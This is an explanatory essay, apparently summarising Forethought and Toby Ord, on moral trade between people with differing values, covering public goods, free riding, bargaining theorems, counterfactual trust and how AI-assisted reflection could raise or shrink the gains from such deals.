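The gain from trade rises with every step towards agreement until the shared good is worth slightly less than the private one. Once the shared good is worth more, each person funds it without a deal, and the gain from trade drops to zero. Convergence therefore removes the need for trade only at the very end of the process, and until then it greatly increases the gains. Everyone still ends up with slightly more after the drop than the best deal would have given them before it. The drop is sudden because everyone has the same linear values. If people's values differed or had diminishing returns, some people would start funding the shared good earlier than others.

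### Ten billion people and $100 trillion

Forethought has a second model, which adds ordinary needs. Person i's score is

uᵢ = √xᵢ + 0.025yᵢ + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

where xᵢ is what she spends on basics such as food and shelter, yᵢ is what she spends on self-simulations, and g is everybody's total spending on the shared good. The square root means that each extra dollar on basics does less than the last. A dollar of self-simulations is worth 5 billion times as much to her as a dollar of the shared good. Total wealth is $100 trillion, and there are 10 billion people.

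| Who decides | Basics | Self-simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person controls everything | $400 | $100 trillion minus $400 | $0 |
| 10 billion people with equal shares, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people with equal shares, coordinating | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Once a person has spent x dollars on basics, the next dollar spent on them adds 1/(2√x) to her score, while a dollar spent on self-simulations always adds 0.025. The two are equal at x = 400, so she spends $400 on basics and then switches to self-simulations. This holds both for a person who controls everything and for a person with an equal share of $10,000. Neither spends anything on the shared good, because a dollar spent on it adds only 5 × 10⁻¹² to her score.

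If everyone acts together, each extra dollar a person gives to the shared good comes with a dollar from everyone else. The resulting 10 billion dollars are worth 10 billion × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to her. This is twice what she gets from a dollar of self-simulations, so she stops buying them. She also spends less on basics, stopping at $100, where the value of another dollar, 1/(2√x), has fallen to 0.05. She gives the other $9,900 to the shared good.

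Coordination moves all the spending on self-simulations to the shared good, but the gain is modest. Without coordination, each person scores 20 from basics and 240 from self-simulations, for a total of 260. With it, she scores 10 from basics and 495 from the shared good, for a total of 505, which is not quite double. The deal is worthwhile only with more than 5 billion people, and there are 10 billion, about twice as many as needed. In the example with a million galaxies, there were a thousand times as many as needed. With 4 billion people, each holding $10,000, nobody would fund the shared good.

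Reflection could raise this gain by strengthening the shared concern. If everyone came to care twice as much about the shared good, each would spend only $25 on basics and the score with coordination would rise to about 1,003. Without coordination, the score would stay at 260, because people would still put all their spare money into self-simulations.

Forethought thinks it quite plausible that people will value private goods a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones, and somewhat plausible that the ratio will reach a few billion. Nobody has good evidence on the ratio. One commenter on *effective altruism and free riding* argued that people could value their private goals so much more than shared ones that everyone does better by pursuing their own. That may well be true for two people, but a billion people do better by cooperating if each values the shared good more than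 a billionth as much as the private one.

The members of any group that shares a goal can trade with each other, even if not everyone converges on that goal, and a smaller group sometimes has more to gain. Forethought describes a nationalist who values self-simulations at 1 per unit of resources, her nation's good at 0.01, and the universal good, which everyone shares, at 0.0001. If she coordinates with a billion fellow nationalists, each unit she gives up is worth 10 million to her. If she coordinates with all 10 billion people on the universal good, it is worth only 1 million. She would choose the nation unless reflection made her care more than ten times as much about the universal good.

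### Free riding

A million people can all see that a deal is good for them and still fail to make it, because each would gain by free riding. If everyone else funds the shared good and one person simulates herself instead, she gets 1,000.999 units rather than 1,000. If everyone does the same, they each get 1. Free riding is difficult to prevent here because nobody can exclude a free rider from a moral public good.

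Governments prevent it by taxing people. Forethought currently thinks this is the best approach, and favours spreading power widely under a government that can tax people for the shared goods they vote for. But a tax also takes money from people who don't value the good. In the model with 10 billion people, someone who cared nothing for the shared good and had to pay $9,900 like everyone else would fall from 260 to 10. Ord's moral trades are voluntary, and this person would never have agreed to the tax. Taxation captures the gains without such losses only if almost everyone converges on the shared goal.

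Social pressure can also work. Friedman thought it could be enough in small communities but would be much harder to rely on in large, impersonal ones. Forethought guesses that it works only in groups of up to a few hundred or a few thousand people.

A voluntary contract would be better than either, since nobody would have to pay for what she didn't want. Forethought was at first hopeful that advanced AI would make such contracts work, but became sceptical. The simplest kind is an assurance contract, in which each person promises to pay if enough others promise too. One stubborn or confused person can block a contract that requires everyone to sign, but if it requires only 90 percent, each person has a reason to leave the signing to others.

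Forethought models the second version. Suppose 1,000 people value a dollar of the shared good at 1 percent of a dollar of self-simulations, and each pays $1 if at least 900 sign. When the contract succeeds, $900 goes to the shared good, which is worth $9 to each person. Someone whose signature makes the difference gains $8 by signing. Someone who signs when 900 others already have wastes her dollar. For people to be willing to go either way,

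(chance that exactly 899 others sign) × 8 = chance that at least 900 others sign

This balances when each person signs with a probability of about 89.5 percent, and the contract then succeeds about 33 percent of the time. Another possible outcome is that nobody signs, because no single signature would make a difference.

The contract is more likely to succeed when the gains are larger. In a population of 100 million who value the shared good at 0.1 percent of the private one, the contract succeeds with 99 percent probability. If they value it at 0.001 percent, the probability is 0.001 percent, even though each person would get $900 of value for her dollar. Partial convergence therefore also helps trade by making people care more about the shared good, although in the model people decide only once and at the same time, without seeing what others do.

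Other designs don't do much better. One pays signers a small sum if the contract fails, but people are mainly tempted not to sign because they hope it will succeed without them. Another, quadratic funding, needs outside money to match people's donations. Forethought cites a proof by Saijo and Yamato (2010) that no voluntary design can guarantee that everyone contributes to some kinds of one-shot scheme. It has spent less time on schemes with several rounds, in which people can see who paid before.

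Advanced technology might also open a new way to free ride. Suppose someone expects a contract that will include only those who care about the shared good. She can alter herself so that she no longer cares, and the organisers will leave her out because she would refuse to pay. By her original values she has done well, since the others fund the good and she keeps her money. But if everyone does the same, there is no deal. The organisers could commit to offering the contract to everyone who ever cared and cancelling it if anyone refuses. People would then race to alter themselves before the organisers could make that commitment.

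AI-assisted reflection would make this hard to police. A person who can choose which arguments she hears, and when to stop, could talk herself out of a burdensome moral concern and sincerely report that she had thought it through. Other people would see only that her values had changed.

Free riding would disappear under evidential cooperation, the cooperation between distant agents that Treutlein models. Someone who reasons this way treats her own choice as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere in the universe will choose, so she expects them to fund a good they all value if she does and to keep their money if she doesn't. Forethought notes that even a dictator would then have reason to fund shared goods, without needing partners on Earth. The argument depends on a disputed theory of rational choice and on how closely the agents' decisions match.

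### When a shared goal isn't enough

The models assume that people spend more on the shared good when it becomes cheaper. Forethought admits that people today mostly don't. When they learn that some charities do vastly more good per dollar than others, they very rarely change how much of their income they give. They act as if they had set aside a fixed share for moral purposes. If so, even a deal that makes the shared good billions of times cheaper would not change how much they give.

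One explanation is that a person's spending results from a bargain between two parts of herself, one that cares only about private goods and one that cares only about shared goods. Forethought shows that if both parts have values of the same form, they will divide her money in the same proportion however rich she is. In this model, the altruistic part values only what she spends on the shared good, not how much of it exists. Other people have nothing to offer her because she places no value on their contributions. Reflection would help only if it made her care about how much of the good exists rather than how much she contributes.

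Unequal shares are sometimes better for the shared good. With diminishing returns on private spending, one very rich person runs out of things to want for herself sooner than billions of people do, so Forethought finds that she gives more to the shared good than a population that can't coordinate. A population that can coordinate usually gives the most. One exception is when each person wants only one unit of private goods and puts that unit first even when everyone is coordinating, because N people then keep N units for themselves and a single ruler keeps only one.

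A shared goal can also be worthless or bad. Forethought imagines a coalition that agrees to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to leave huge regions of space as nature preserves. The members gain by their own values, but someone who thinks that punishment is cruel and empty nature has no value would rather they had never coordinated and had spent the resources on themselves. Forethought doubts that this happens often enough to outweigh the benefits, since most people's values aren't directly opposed, but concludes that what people's shared goals are may matter more than how strongly they care about them.

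### Paying for a change that was coming anyway

Even when there is something to trade, the prospect of convergence makes people less willing to make a deal because it weakens counterfactual trust. In this example, that is Victoria's confidence that Paul would have gone on eating meat without the deal. Ord distinguishes this from factual trust, her confidence that Paul is keeping his side of the deal.

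People can build factual trust by showing each other receipts at the end of the tax year, or by putting money in escrow that they forfeit if they cheat. Their moral views also affect how far they can be trusted. Ord notes that under most forms of consequentialism, a person should break an unenforceable deal if doing so didn't hurt her reputation, whereas someone who thinks it is always wrong to lie or break a promise makes a reliable partner. If reflection made everyone a consequentialist, people would need more receipts and escrow for whatever trades remained.

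None of this helps with counterfactual trust, which is trust that the other party would not have done the same thing anyway. A greengrocer's customers don't worry about this, because he was never going to give them the vegetables for free. But Paul himself may not know what he would have done without the deal. Ord thinks that contract law can't help here and that the problem grows with time, because it is harder to say what someone would have been doing many years from now. He suggests deals of about a year between friends or people whose character is well known.

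The prospect of AI-assisted reflection gives Victoria a reason to doubt the deal, because Paul might give up meat without it. This doubt would shrink her gift well before it ruled out a deal. In the invented scores, Paul's vegetarianism is worth 10 to her and giving 1 percent costs her 2, for a gain of 8. If she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that he will soon give up meat anyway, her expected gain falls to 3. At 80 percent it is zero, so she will no longer give 1 percent, though she might still give less. At 90 percent she would pay up to half a percent, and Paul would accept anything above 0.2 percent. Once she is more than 96 percent sure, no gift would be acceptable to both.

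Victoria has a reason to wait and see what Paul decides. By his present values, Paul has a reason to trade before he reflects, because if he comes to care about animals first, he will give up meat for nothing and the poor will get none of Victoria's money. He might want to make the trade quickly, put off talking to his AI adviser, or keep quiet about what he concludes. Ord warns of a cruder version, in which someone who thinks animals don't matter starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He thinks such incentives could cancel out a significant part of the value of moral trade in some areas. He doesn't expect them to make it harmful on balance, because people would stop making offers they believed made things worse.

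A yearly deal limits the damage, since Victoria can trade for one year of Paul's vegetarianism while he makes up his mind. A permanent division of galaxies can't be made a year at a time, so a side that expects the other to come to agree with it would do better to wait.

Forethought expects that superintelligence could enable "iron-clad contracts", but these would mostly solve the problem of factual trust. For counterfactual trust, Victoria would need a forecast of where Paul's reflection would end. An AI adviser that knew him well might be able to make one, but Paul would have a reason to withhold it if it showed that he was about to change his mind. Victoria could take his refusal to share it as a sign of this.

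The deal itself might also cause the convergence. Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just things, and Ord suggests that someone who acts compassionately as part of a trade may become more compassionate. After a few years of vegetarian meals, Paul might come to care about animals and no longer need Victoria's money to stay vegetarian. She might then suspect that he would have given up meat anyway, even though her payments had changed him.

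## When reflection clarifies values and facts

Clarification gave Victoria and Paul a better deal, in which he kept eating beef and she gave to a more effective charity. The invented scores illustrate how much they could gain. Suppose beef accounts for 2 percent of the suffering behind his meals but four fifths of what he would miss, and the better charity does three times as much good per dollar. Victoria can then give half a percent of her income instead of 1 percent. Her score rises from 8 to 8.8, because she loses very little by letting him eat beef and saves half of her gift. Paul's score rises from 4 to 7.3.

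But knowing more doesn't always help. People who know their own values precisely can bargain harder, and some deals are possible only while nobody knows how a question will turn out.

### Agreeing about the facts

Rebecca and Christopher gave to Oxfam because they thought their gifts to the two gun charities would cancel out. But Ord points out that people on opposite sides may each think their own campaign works better, perhaps because they find their own arguments stronger and expect them to win more people over.

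If each believes that their own campaign is twice as effective as the other, Rebecca thinks that $1,000 to each side does as much for gun rights as $500 to her charity alone. She will prefer to see $2,000 go to Oxfam only if a dollar to Oxfam is worth more than a quarter of a dollar to her cause. Christopher reasons in the same way. More generally, if each thinks their own campaign is k times as effective as the other, the swap is worth making when

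value of a dollar to Oxfam > (1 − 1/k)/2

where the value is in dollars to their own cause. This is the earlier condition for funding a hybrid good, with the other person's spending valued at −1/k.

| How effective each thinks their own campaign is, compared with the other | What a dollar to Oxfam must be worth |
|---|---|
| Equally effective | Anything above 0 |
| 1.2 times as effective | More than 0.083 (a twelfth) |
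| Twice as effective | More than 0.25 |
| Five times as effective | More than 0.40 |
| The other campaign achieves nothing | More than 0.50 |

If a dollar to Oxfam is worth 20 cents to each of them, and each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's, they will refuse the swap, because the $2,000 for Oxfam is worth $400 to each and the fight over the bill is worth $500. If their AI advisers then take them through the evidence on lobbying, and each lowers the estimate to 1.2 times, the fight is worth only $167 and each gains $233 by swapping. They still disagree about guns as much as before.

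Christopher and Rebecca can't both be right that their own campaign is the more effective one. Once they agree on the facts, they can always find a rate at which to cancel their gifts without either side losing ground. Suppose the evidence shows that the gun control campaign achieves twice as much per dollar. Christopher will now refuse to swap $1,000 for $1,000, because his side was winning. But if he withdraws $500 and Rebecca withdraws $1,000, the balance over the bill does not change. Oxfam gets $1,500, which is worth $300 to each of them.

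This assumes that the campaigns have no other effects that matter. Ord notes that they might also educate the public or make politics more partisan, and that both sides would care about this. He expects such effects to be small compared with the value each donor places on the donation, and thinks the two sides could often find a compromise charity that does enough good to outweigh them.

### Finding the deals

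Before the 2012 US presidential election, a website called Repledge tried to arrange moral trades between Republican and Democratic donors. Users would name a party and an alternative charity, and the site would match Republican dollars with Democratic ones and send both to the charities. Its founder asked the Federal Election Commission for legal advice, the commissioners split 3–3, and the site went offline before redirecting any donations. Ord knows of no legal obstacle to a similar site for donations that aren't election contributions.

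He suggests that donors could also state an exchange rate. A donor might offer up to $6,000 to her charity but agree to cancel each dollar against 80 cents pledged to the opposing charity. The site would then match offers as a stock exchange does.

Clearer facts would help such a market a lot. Suppose a donor values a dollar to the compromise charity as much as 10 cents to her own campaign, and thinks her campaign is twice as effective as the other side's. She should then demand that the other side withdraw at least $1.50 for each dollar she withdraws. If donors on the other side think the same about their own campaign, nobody can trade. If both sides instead think their own campaign is only 1.2 times as effective, each will settle for about 96 cents, and the site can match them.

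Most small moral trades never happen because nobody looks for them. In an example from Forethought, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about littering, so Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering. Both are pleased, but neither would have gone searching for the other. A town of 10,000 people contains about 50 million pairs, and almost nobody knows what strangers would give up and for what. Ord would like to see something like eBay or Craigslist for moral services, possibly with its own currency.

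Forethought expects that an enormous number of superintelligent AI delegates will have abundant time to find deals that benefit everyone involved, using a tiny amount of resources compared with the gains. This could matter most to small minorities. For example, if most people care little about the welfare of digital minds but could improve it cheaply, the few who care a lot could pay the others to do so.

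Nobody has tested this, and Forethought treats the share of possible gains people would capture as an open question that depends partly on institutions. A delegate also needs instructions. If Paul can't say whether he would miss beef or chicken more, his delegate can't offer Victoria the better deal. So reflection and search would make each other more useful. But Paul may not want his delegate to pass this information on to Victoria's.

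### What the other side can't check

Victoria doesn't know how much Paul would miss meat, and he has a reason to exaggerate. If she thinks giving it up would be very hard for him, she will offer to give more money to the poor. She also has a reason to play down how much she cares about animals. Either of them may hold out too long and lose a deal that both would have liked.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that better bargaining rules generally can't eliminate this problem. In their model, a seller has one object that a buyer may want. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but knows only the range and probabilities of the other's value. The two values are independent, their ranges overlap, and every value within each range is possible. Both people care only about their average gain, and either can refuse to take part. Unless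 an outsider subsidises them, no set of rules can guarantee that the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.

The difficulty is that people need a reason to report their values honestly. A coordinator could ask both people for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, charge her the value the seller reported and pay the seller the value the buyer reported. Neither can improve their own price by lying, so both tell the truth, and every worthwhile sale happens. But if the seller's value is 0.3 and the buyer's is 0.7, the buyer pays 0.3, the seller receives 0.7, and the coordinator loses 0.4. The sale creates a gain of only 0.4, and each person receives all of it. Garratt and Pycia explain that, in general, each side needs a reward for revealing its value, and the gains from trade are too small to cover both rewards.

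In the standard example, the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If every worthwhile sale happened, the gain would average 1/6, or about 0.167. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that the best possible rules produce a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The average gain is then 9/64, or about 0.141, which is 84 percent of the full amount. Capturing the full gain would require an outside subsidy of 1/6, equal to the gain itself.

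One simple game does as well as any set of rules can. The buyer and seller each name a price at the same time, and they trade at the average of the two only if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, a seller with value s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value b offers 2b/3 + 1/12. If the object is worth 0.5 to the seller and 0.7 to the buyer, he asks for 0.58 and she offers 0.55. They don't trade, although both would have gained at a price of 0.6. About 44 percent of worthwhile sales fail this way, but they are the ones with the least to gain.

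Moral trade may be harder than this in one respect, because a greedy seller who exaggerates at least knows that he is being greedy, while Paul would be exaggerating for the sake of the poor. If Paul thinks only consequences matter, he might consider it his duty. But Myerson and Satterthwaite assume that people lie whenever it gets them a better deal, which friends and people with strict views about lying may not do.

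Garratt and Pycia conclude that the theorem also depends on quasi-linear utility, the assumption that each extra dollar is worth the same to a person however many she already has and whether or not she gets the object. The assumption may be nearly true for a gift of a few hundred dollars to a large charity. It is less plausible if Victoria has to give up a large part of her income, or if two groups are bargaining over most of what they own.

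Which values are possible also matters. Myerson and Satterthwaite describe a case in which an object is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer. If they trade at a price of 2 whenever both are willing, they never miss a worthwhile sale. Some moral views might follow this pattern, with most people either barely minding a concession or refusing it outright. But if every value in between has even a small chance of occurring, no rules can achieve full efficiency.

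Victoria and Paul could also agree on part of a deal, such as eating meat only on weekends, whereas the object in the original theorem is indivisible. *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining* (McKelvey and Page, 2000) extends the theorem to some trades in which people choose an amount. It finds that when both sides have private information, the expected result leans towards what would have happened without an agreement. Such people would tend to make deals that are too small and miss others altogether.

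### When it helps to know less about your own values

If the other side can't verify your values, it isn't obvious that you should want to know them exactly. In *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade*, Schottmüller (2023) asked how much a buyer and seller should know about their own values to maximize the average gain from trade.

In one version of the standard example, the buyer learns only whether her value is above 1/3, and the seller learns only whether his is below 2/3. They trade at a price of 1/2 if both conditions hold. In that case, the buyer's value averages 2/3 and the seller's averages 1/3, so both are willing to trade at that price. The average gain is 4/27, or about 0.148, which is more than the best possible rules can achieve when both people know their values exactly.

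| What each side knows about its own value | Average gain | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Only the range from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Whether it is above or below one cut-off | 0.148 | 89% |
| Which of four bands it falls in | 0.163 | 97.5% |
| Exactly what it is, in private | 0.141 | 84% |
| Exactly what it is, and what the other's is | 0.167 | 100% |

The figures for one cut-off and four bands use the best choice of bands. Vague knowledge helps because someone who doesn't know her exact value has less room to exploit it. But vague knowledge also leads to some bad trades. If the object is worth 0.35 to the buyer and 0.6 to the seller, both get a yes, they trade at 0.5, and both lose.

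If Paul knows nothing about his own preferences, he and Victoria may never find a deal. With a little reflection, he learns that he could give up meat quite easily, and he accepts a standard offer of 1 percent. If he keeps reflecting until he knows the smallest gift he would accept, he can calculate how much to exaggerate it. So if Victoria can't check what he says, further reflection could reduce their combined gains on average.

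AI-assisted reflection makes it hard to stay in the middle of the table. Paul could ask his adviser for an exact figure at any time, and Victoria couldn't tell whether he had. Even if he preferred not to know, he would have trouble convincing her of that.

Schottmüller describes a solution by Gottardi and Mezzetti. A mediator goes back and forth between two people who don't know their own values at first, and tells each of them a little more at every visit. What one person learns depends on what the other learned earlier, and this lets them capture the full gain. An AI system that advised both Victoria and Paul could be this mediator. But they would both have to let it decide how much they learned about themselves and when, whereas the point of AI-assisted reflection was that the person chooses what to ask.

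It would be simpler for Paul and Victoria to show each other everything. Private information causes no loss when each side knows both values. An adviser that knew Paul well could certify to Victoria how much he would miss meat, if she trusted it. She could draw her own conclusions if he refused to share the certification, just as she could if he withheld a forecast of where his reflection would end.

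A large market is another solution. Schottmüller notes later work showing that a double auction, in which buyers and sellers submit prices, becomes efficient as the number of participants grows. When hundreds of vegetarians and hundreds of meat eaters make offers, nobody gains much by exaggerating, because someone else will take the deal. So AI delegates might do more good by bringing many people into one market than by negotiating skilfully for any one of them.

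### Bets that better forecasts remove

Ord mentions that much stock market trading happens only because people disagree about what a share will be worth. People with different moral views can trade for the same reason. Say Victoria thinks there is an 80 percent chance that cell-grown meat will be cheaper than farmed meat in ten years, and Paul thinks the chance is 20 percent. They agree that whoever is wrong will give $1,000 to the other's favourite charity. Each thinks they have an 80 percent chance of winning, so each expects an average gain of $600 for their own cause. The bet needs a difference in moral views as well as in forecasts, because if they favoured the same charity, it would get $1,000 whoever won.

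Now both consult good AI advisers and get the same forecast. If it is 50 percent, neither expects to gain. If it is anything else, one expects to lose as much as the other expects to win. Either way, they no longer have a bet that both want to make. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* predicts that investors with superintelligent advice would likewise disagree less often about the future and therefore trade less, all else equal.

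Victoria and Paul haven't lost much. Their expected gains of $600 each couldn't both have been right, because every dollar one cause won would have come from the other side. On any single forecast, the gains add up to zero. A disagreement about the facts prevented a good deal between Rebecca and Christopher, but here it made a deal with no overall gain look good. Better information helps in both cases, although someone who only counted deals would see one more for Rebecca and Christopher and one fewer for Victoria and Paul.

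### Deals that need an open question

Other deals, such as insurance, depend on uncertainty that both sides share, and can be worth making even when everyone agrees on the odds. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes two people who face two equally likely outcomes. In one, the first will have 100 units of resources and the second 25, and in the other the amounts are reversed. Each values resources at their square root, so without a deal the expected value for each is 7.5. If they agree in advance to split everything evenly, each will have 62.5 units either way, which each values at about 7.9.

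If they learn the outcome before making the agreement, whoever is about to get 100 units has no reason to share, so their average score stays at 7.5. Economists call this loss of insurance from learning the truth early the Hirshleifer effect.

The name comes from Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), which makes the textbook assumption of perfect and costless markets. Hirshleifer asked how much a whole community should pay an outsider to tell everyone at once which future would come about, and answered "NONE". Still Titled's blog post *social value of homo economicus* (2009) quotes this passage and objects that the conclusion goes against common sense and experience.

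The objection is right about most information, because people can usually do something with it. Farmers who know that a drought is coming can plant different crops, and Paul can send his money to a better charity. Hirshleifer's conclusion makes sense when information shows who will get what but can't change the total. So whether an answer increases or reduces the gains from trade depends on whether people can use it to produce something better or only to find out who would have won.

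Forethought applies the idea to the United States and China before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI would rapidly speed up technological progress. Suppose one of them will end up with 10,000 units of resources and the other with 1, and each cares about the order of magnitude of what it gets. At even odds, each would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of the gamble. A deal therefore needs only 200 of the 10,000 units to satisfy both, which leaves a surplus of 9,800.

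| Chance that the US comes out ahead | Surplus from a deal | Share of all resources |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 | 98% |
| 90% | 6,016 | 60% |
| 99% | 879 | 9% |

As the outcome becomes clearer, the surplus shrinks, because the likely winner wants more before it will agree to share. New evidence could instead move the odds back towards 50 percent and increase the surplus, but both sides should expect it to fall on average. For example, if the likely winner's chance is now 90 percent, new evidence might move it to 99 percent or 81 percent with equal probability. The surplus would then be 879 or about 8,256, an average of about 4,570, compared with 6,016 now.

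Such an agreement is moral trade only to the extent that the two powers want resources for different moral ends. But it matters for moral trade either way, because it would leave more than one value system in place, and these could trade later. This is partly why Forethought favours such agreements. If each side waits until it knows who will win, there may be only one value system left.

### Ava and Ben

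The open question can also be a moral one. Forethought imagines that Ava would be very motivated to do good if moral realism, roughly the view that there are facts about right and wrong that don't depend on what anyone thinks, turned out to be true. Ben's moral motives don't depend on whether it is true. So Ava cares much more than Ben about having resources in the case where moral realism is true, and they can trade on this difference.

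In a hypothetical example, Ava and Ben both think moral realism is 50 percent likely, and each has 1 unit of resources. A unit is worth 10 to Ava if moral realism is true and 1 if it is false. It is worth 1 to Ben either way. They agree that Ben will give Ava 0.5 units if moral realism is true and Ava will give Ben 0.75 units if it is false.

| | Holds if realism is true | Holds if realism is false | Average score |
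|---|---|---|---|
| Ava, no deal | 1 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Ava, with the deal | 1.5 | 0.25 | 7.625 |
| Ben, no deal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben, with the deal | 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.125 |

Both gain even though they agree completely about the odds, whereas in the bet on the price of meat, at most one of them could have been right to expect a gain.

Once Ava and Ben know whether moral realism is true, they have no deal to make. If it is true, Ben would be giving away half a unit for nothing, and if it is false, Ava would be giving away three quarters of a unit. Greater confidence also shrinks the gain, even without certainty. If both think moral realism is 50 percent likely, the best deal that leaves Ben no worse off would raise Ava's score by 4.5. If reflection moved them both to 90 percent, the best such deal would raise her score by only 0.9, and at 99 percent by 0.09. Even if they remained uncertain, reflection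 about values could end the deal by showing Ava that she would care just as much about doing good whether or not moral realism is true.

The deal could also fail if Ava alone knew the answer. She might have asked her AI adviser privately whether moral realism is true. She would be eager to sign if she had learned that it was, and would refuse if she had learned that it wasn't. Ben should therefore worry that she wants the deal because she knows realism is true. On these terms, he should refuse if he thinks there is more than a one in three chance that she already knows the answer.

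How much Ava can gain depends much more on how likely her favoured outcome is than on how strongly she feels about it. In Forethought's worked example, she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that total wellbeing is what matters, in which case resources would do 100 times as much good. Ava and Ben each start with 50 units. They agree that Ben will give her all 50 of his units if this view is correct, and that she will give him 6 of hers if it isn't. Her score rises from 545 to 1,039.6, and his rises from 50 to 50.4.

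Ava can't do much better than that by trading with Ben alone, because buying everything he has only doubles her resources in the case she cares about. If there were many people like Ben, she could sell everything she would have in the other 90 percent of cases and raise her score up to about tenfold. The limit would still be about tenfold even if she thought the resources would do a million times as much good. Forethought concludes that these gains are probably more limited than those from moral public goods.

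Someone must also decide who has won. Ava and Ben could ask a wise friend they both trust, but people rarely settle moral questions firmly enough to compel agreement. Forethought suggests an AI arbiter. Ava and Ben would choose a developer they both roughly trust, agree on the wording of the question and the date of the decision, and require the model to pass tests of fairness and rigour. On that date the model would decide for one of them or cancel the deal.

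Ava and Ben need to sign before anyone knows whether moral realism is true, but they also need to be confident that a trustworthy judge will exist later. This is hard to time because the progress that would produce a good judge might also produce the answer. They could sign now and name a future model as the judge, but they would be trusting something nobody has built.

### Signing too early

One objection to early deals is that people would make them before they had thought enough. They might bet on moral realism because of a confusion that a few weeks of reflection would have cleared up. Forethought takes this objection seriously, comparing it to the reasons for not letting children sign long-term employment contracts. It also cites Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and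 didn't know what the vouchers were worth, so they sold them almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

Mistakes like this could be harder to recover from after advanced AI, because people might not be able to earn their wealth back by working. A deal that ends badly isn't necessarily a mistake, though. If moral realism turns out to be false and Ava has to pay Ben 0.75, she may wish she had never signed, but the deal could still have been good when she made it. It was a mistake only if she could have seen at the time that it was bad, and this is harder to judge once her values have changed too.

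One safeguard is to limit how much people can stake. Forethought suggests a figure such as 10 percent of a person's eventual claim on future resources. This would reduce both the damage from a bad decision and the gains from trade. If Ava could give up at most 0.1 instead of 0.75, and the exchange rate stayed the same, Ben would give up about 0.067. Ava's gain would fall from 2.125 to 0.28 and Ben's from 0.125 to 0.017, so each would lose about 87 percent of their gain.

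People could instead make larger deals and let a judge void the ones that were clearly unwise. Courts can already release people from contracts in extreme cases, such as duress, but not for poor judgement alone. Broader rules would be open to abuse, because whoever lost would have an incentive to claim they hadn't understood the deal. Forethought suggests that the parties could agree in advance to let a future AI model decide whether the deal was badly conceived. It would like to introduce the safest kinds of deal gradually and is confident that allowing some, with the right safeguards, is much better than allowing none. Under such a rule, Ava and Ben would rely on AI to judge both whether moral realism is true and whether they had been foolish to bet on it.

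## When reflection hardens the differences

Ava and Ben still wanted a deal after thinking about it. Reflection could instead harden people's views until they have little to offer each other. They might come to want as much as possible of one exact thing, turn a preference into a prohibition, or learn how best to hurt the other side.

### Wanting as much as possible of one thing

Forethought expects linear values to be much more common in a technologically advanced society than they are now. It thinks it plausible, though it doesn't argue the point at length, that reflection with superintelligent help could be one cause. It is easy to imagine someone discussing her values with an AI adviser and finding no good reason why the billionth happy life should matter less than the first, or why a life in a distant galaxy should matter less than one nearby.

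Wealth could have the same effect without changing anyone's mind, because people who already live comfortably spend their extra money on things they always want more of. Forethought thinks the people who decide society's direction could become millions or even billions of times richer than people are today.

The things people want without limit may have nothing to do with morality. Forethought suggests that someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, want to own galaxies as collector's items, or want more and more shrines to herself. Someone else might want more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has. Two such rivals are as opposed as Rebecca and Christopher were over guns, because whatever puts one ahead puts the other behind. They could agree to build half as much each and stay level, but they would gain only if they had another use for the resources they saved.

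The division of galaxies worked because people with easily satisfied values could sell large claims for very little. As linear values spread, each person who holds them has fewer people to buy from and more people competing to buy. In this example, everyone starts with an equal share, and people with easily satisfied values sell nearly all of theirs.

| Share of people with linear values | How much trade multiplies what each of them holds |
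|---|---|
| 1% | 100 times |
| 10% | 10 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 1.1 times |
| 100% | No gain |

Forethought's rough guess is that altruists are about ten times as common among people with roughly linear values as in the whole population. If all altruists have linear values, then about a tenth of the population does. Suppose one person in a thousand is altruistic. The altruists would start with 0.1 percent of the galaxies and could trade their way up to 1 percent. If reflection and wealth gave everyone linear values, the altruists would stay at 0.1 percent. The last few people with easily satisfied values could demand a lot in exchange for their galaxies, but they wouldn't want much.

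People with linear values could still trade through hybrid goods, but Forethought thinks they are unlikely to gain much when each side's best use of resources is very specific, as it was for the exacting pair in the arrow model.

Shared goods offer more hope, because the million galaxy owners who gained a thousandfold from a shared good also had linear values. So linear values eliminate the gains from dividing up galaxies but not the gains from shared goods, unless people also become so exacting that they see almost no value in anything except their own ideal.

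It isn't clear that reflection would push most people this way. MacAskill, who co-wrote the essay, thinks he would be much more likely to end up with strong preferences about the whole cosmos if humans, aliens and AIs would broadly converge on the same moral views under good conditions. If they wouldn't, he expects his reflective values to be closer to today's common sense. This is one philosopher's guess about himself, but if it holds more widely, such preferences would be most common in a world where many people share them, and people who share all their values have no need to trade.

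### When a preference becomes a prohibition

A side constraint is a moral rule that a person may not break even when breaking it would have better results. Someone who merely prefers not to lie might do so for a large enough gift to Oxfam, but someone who accepts a side constraint against lying would refuse however large the gift.

Ord replies that people with side constraints can still make many trades, because a constraint only stops them from offering the acts it rules out. If Victoria decides that eating meat is wrong whatever the consequences, she can still keep her deal with Paul, because it never required her to eat meat. None of Ord's examples requires either party to break a side constraint.

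Ord accepts that such a person may be less keen to trade. Victoria might now think it far more important to avoid meat herself than to persuade Paul to avoid it. But he thinks that if she avoids meat because it makes animals suffer, she must see at least some value in other people causing less suffering.

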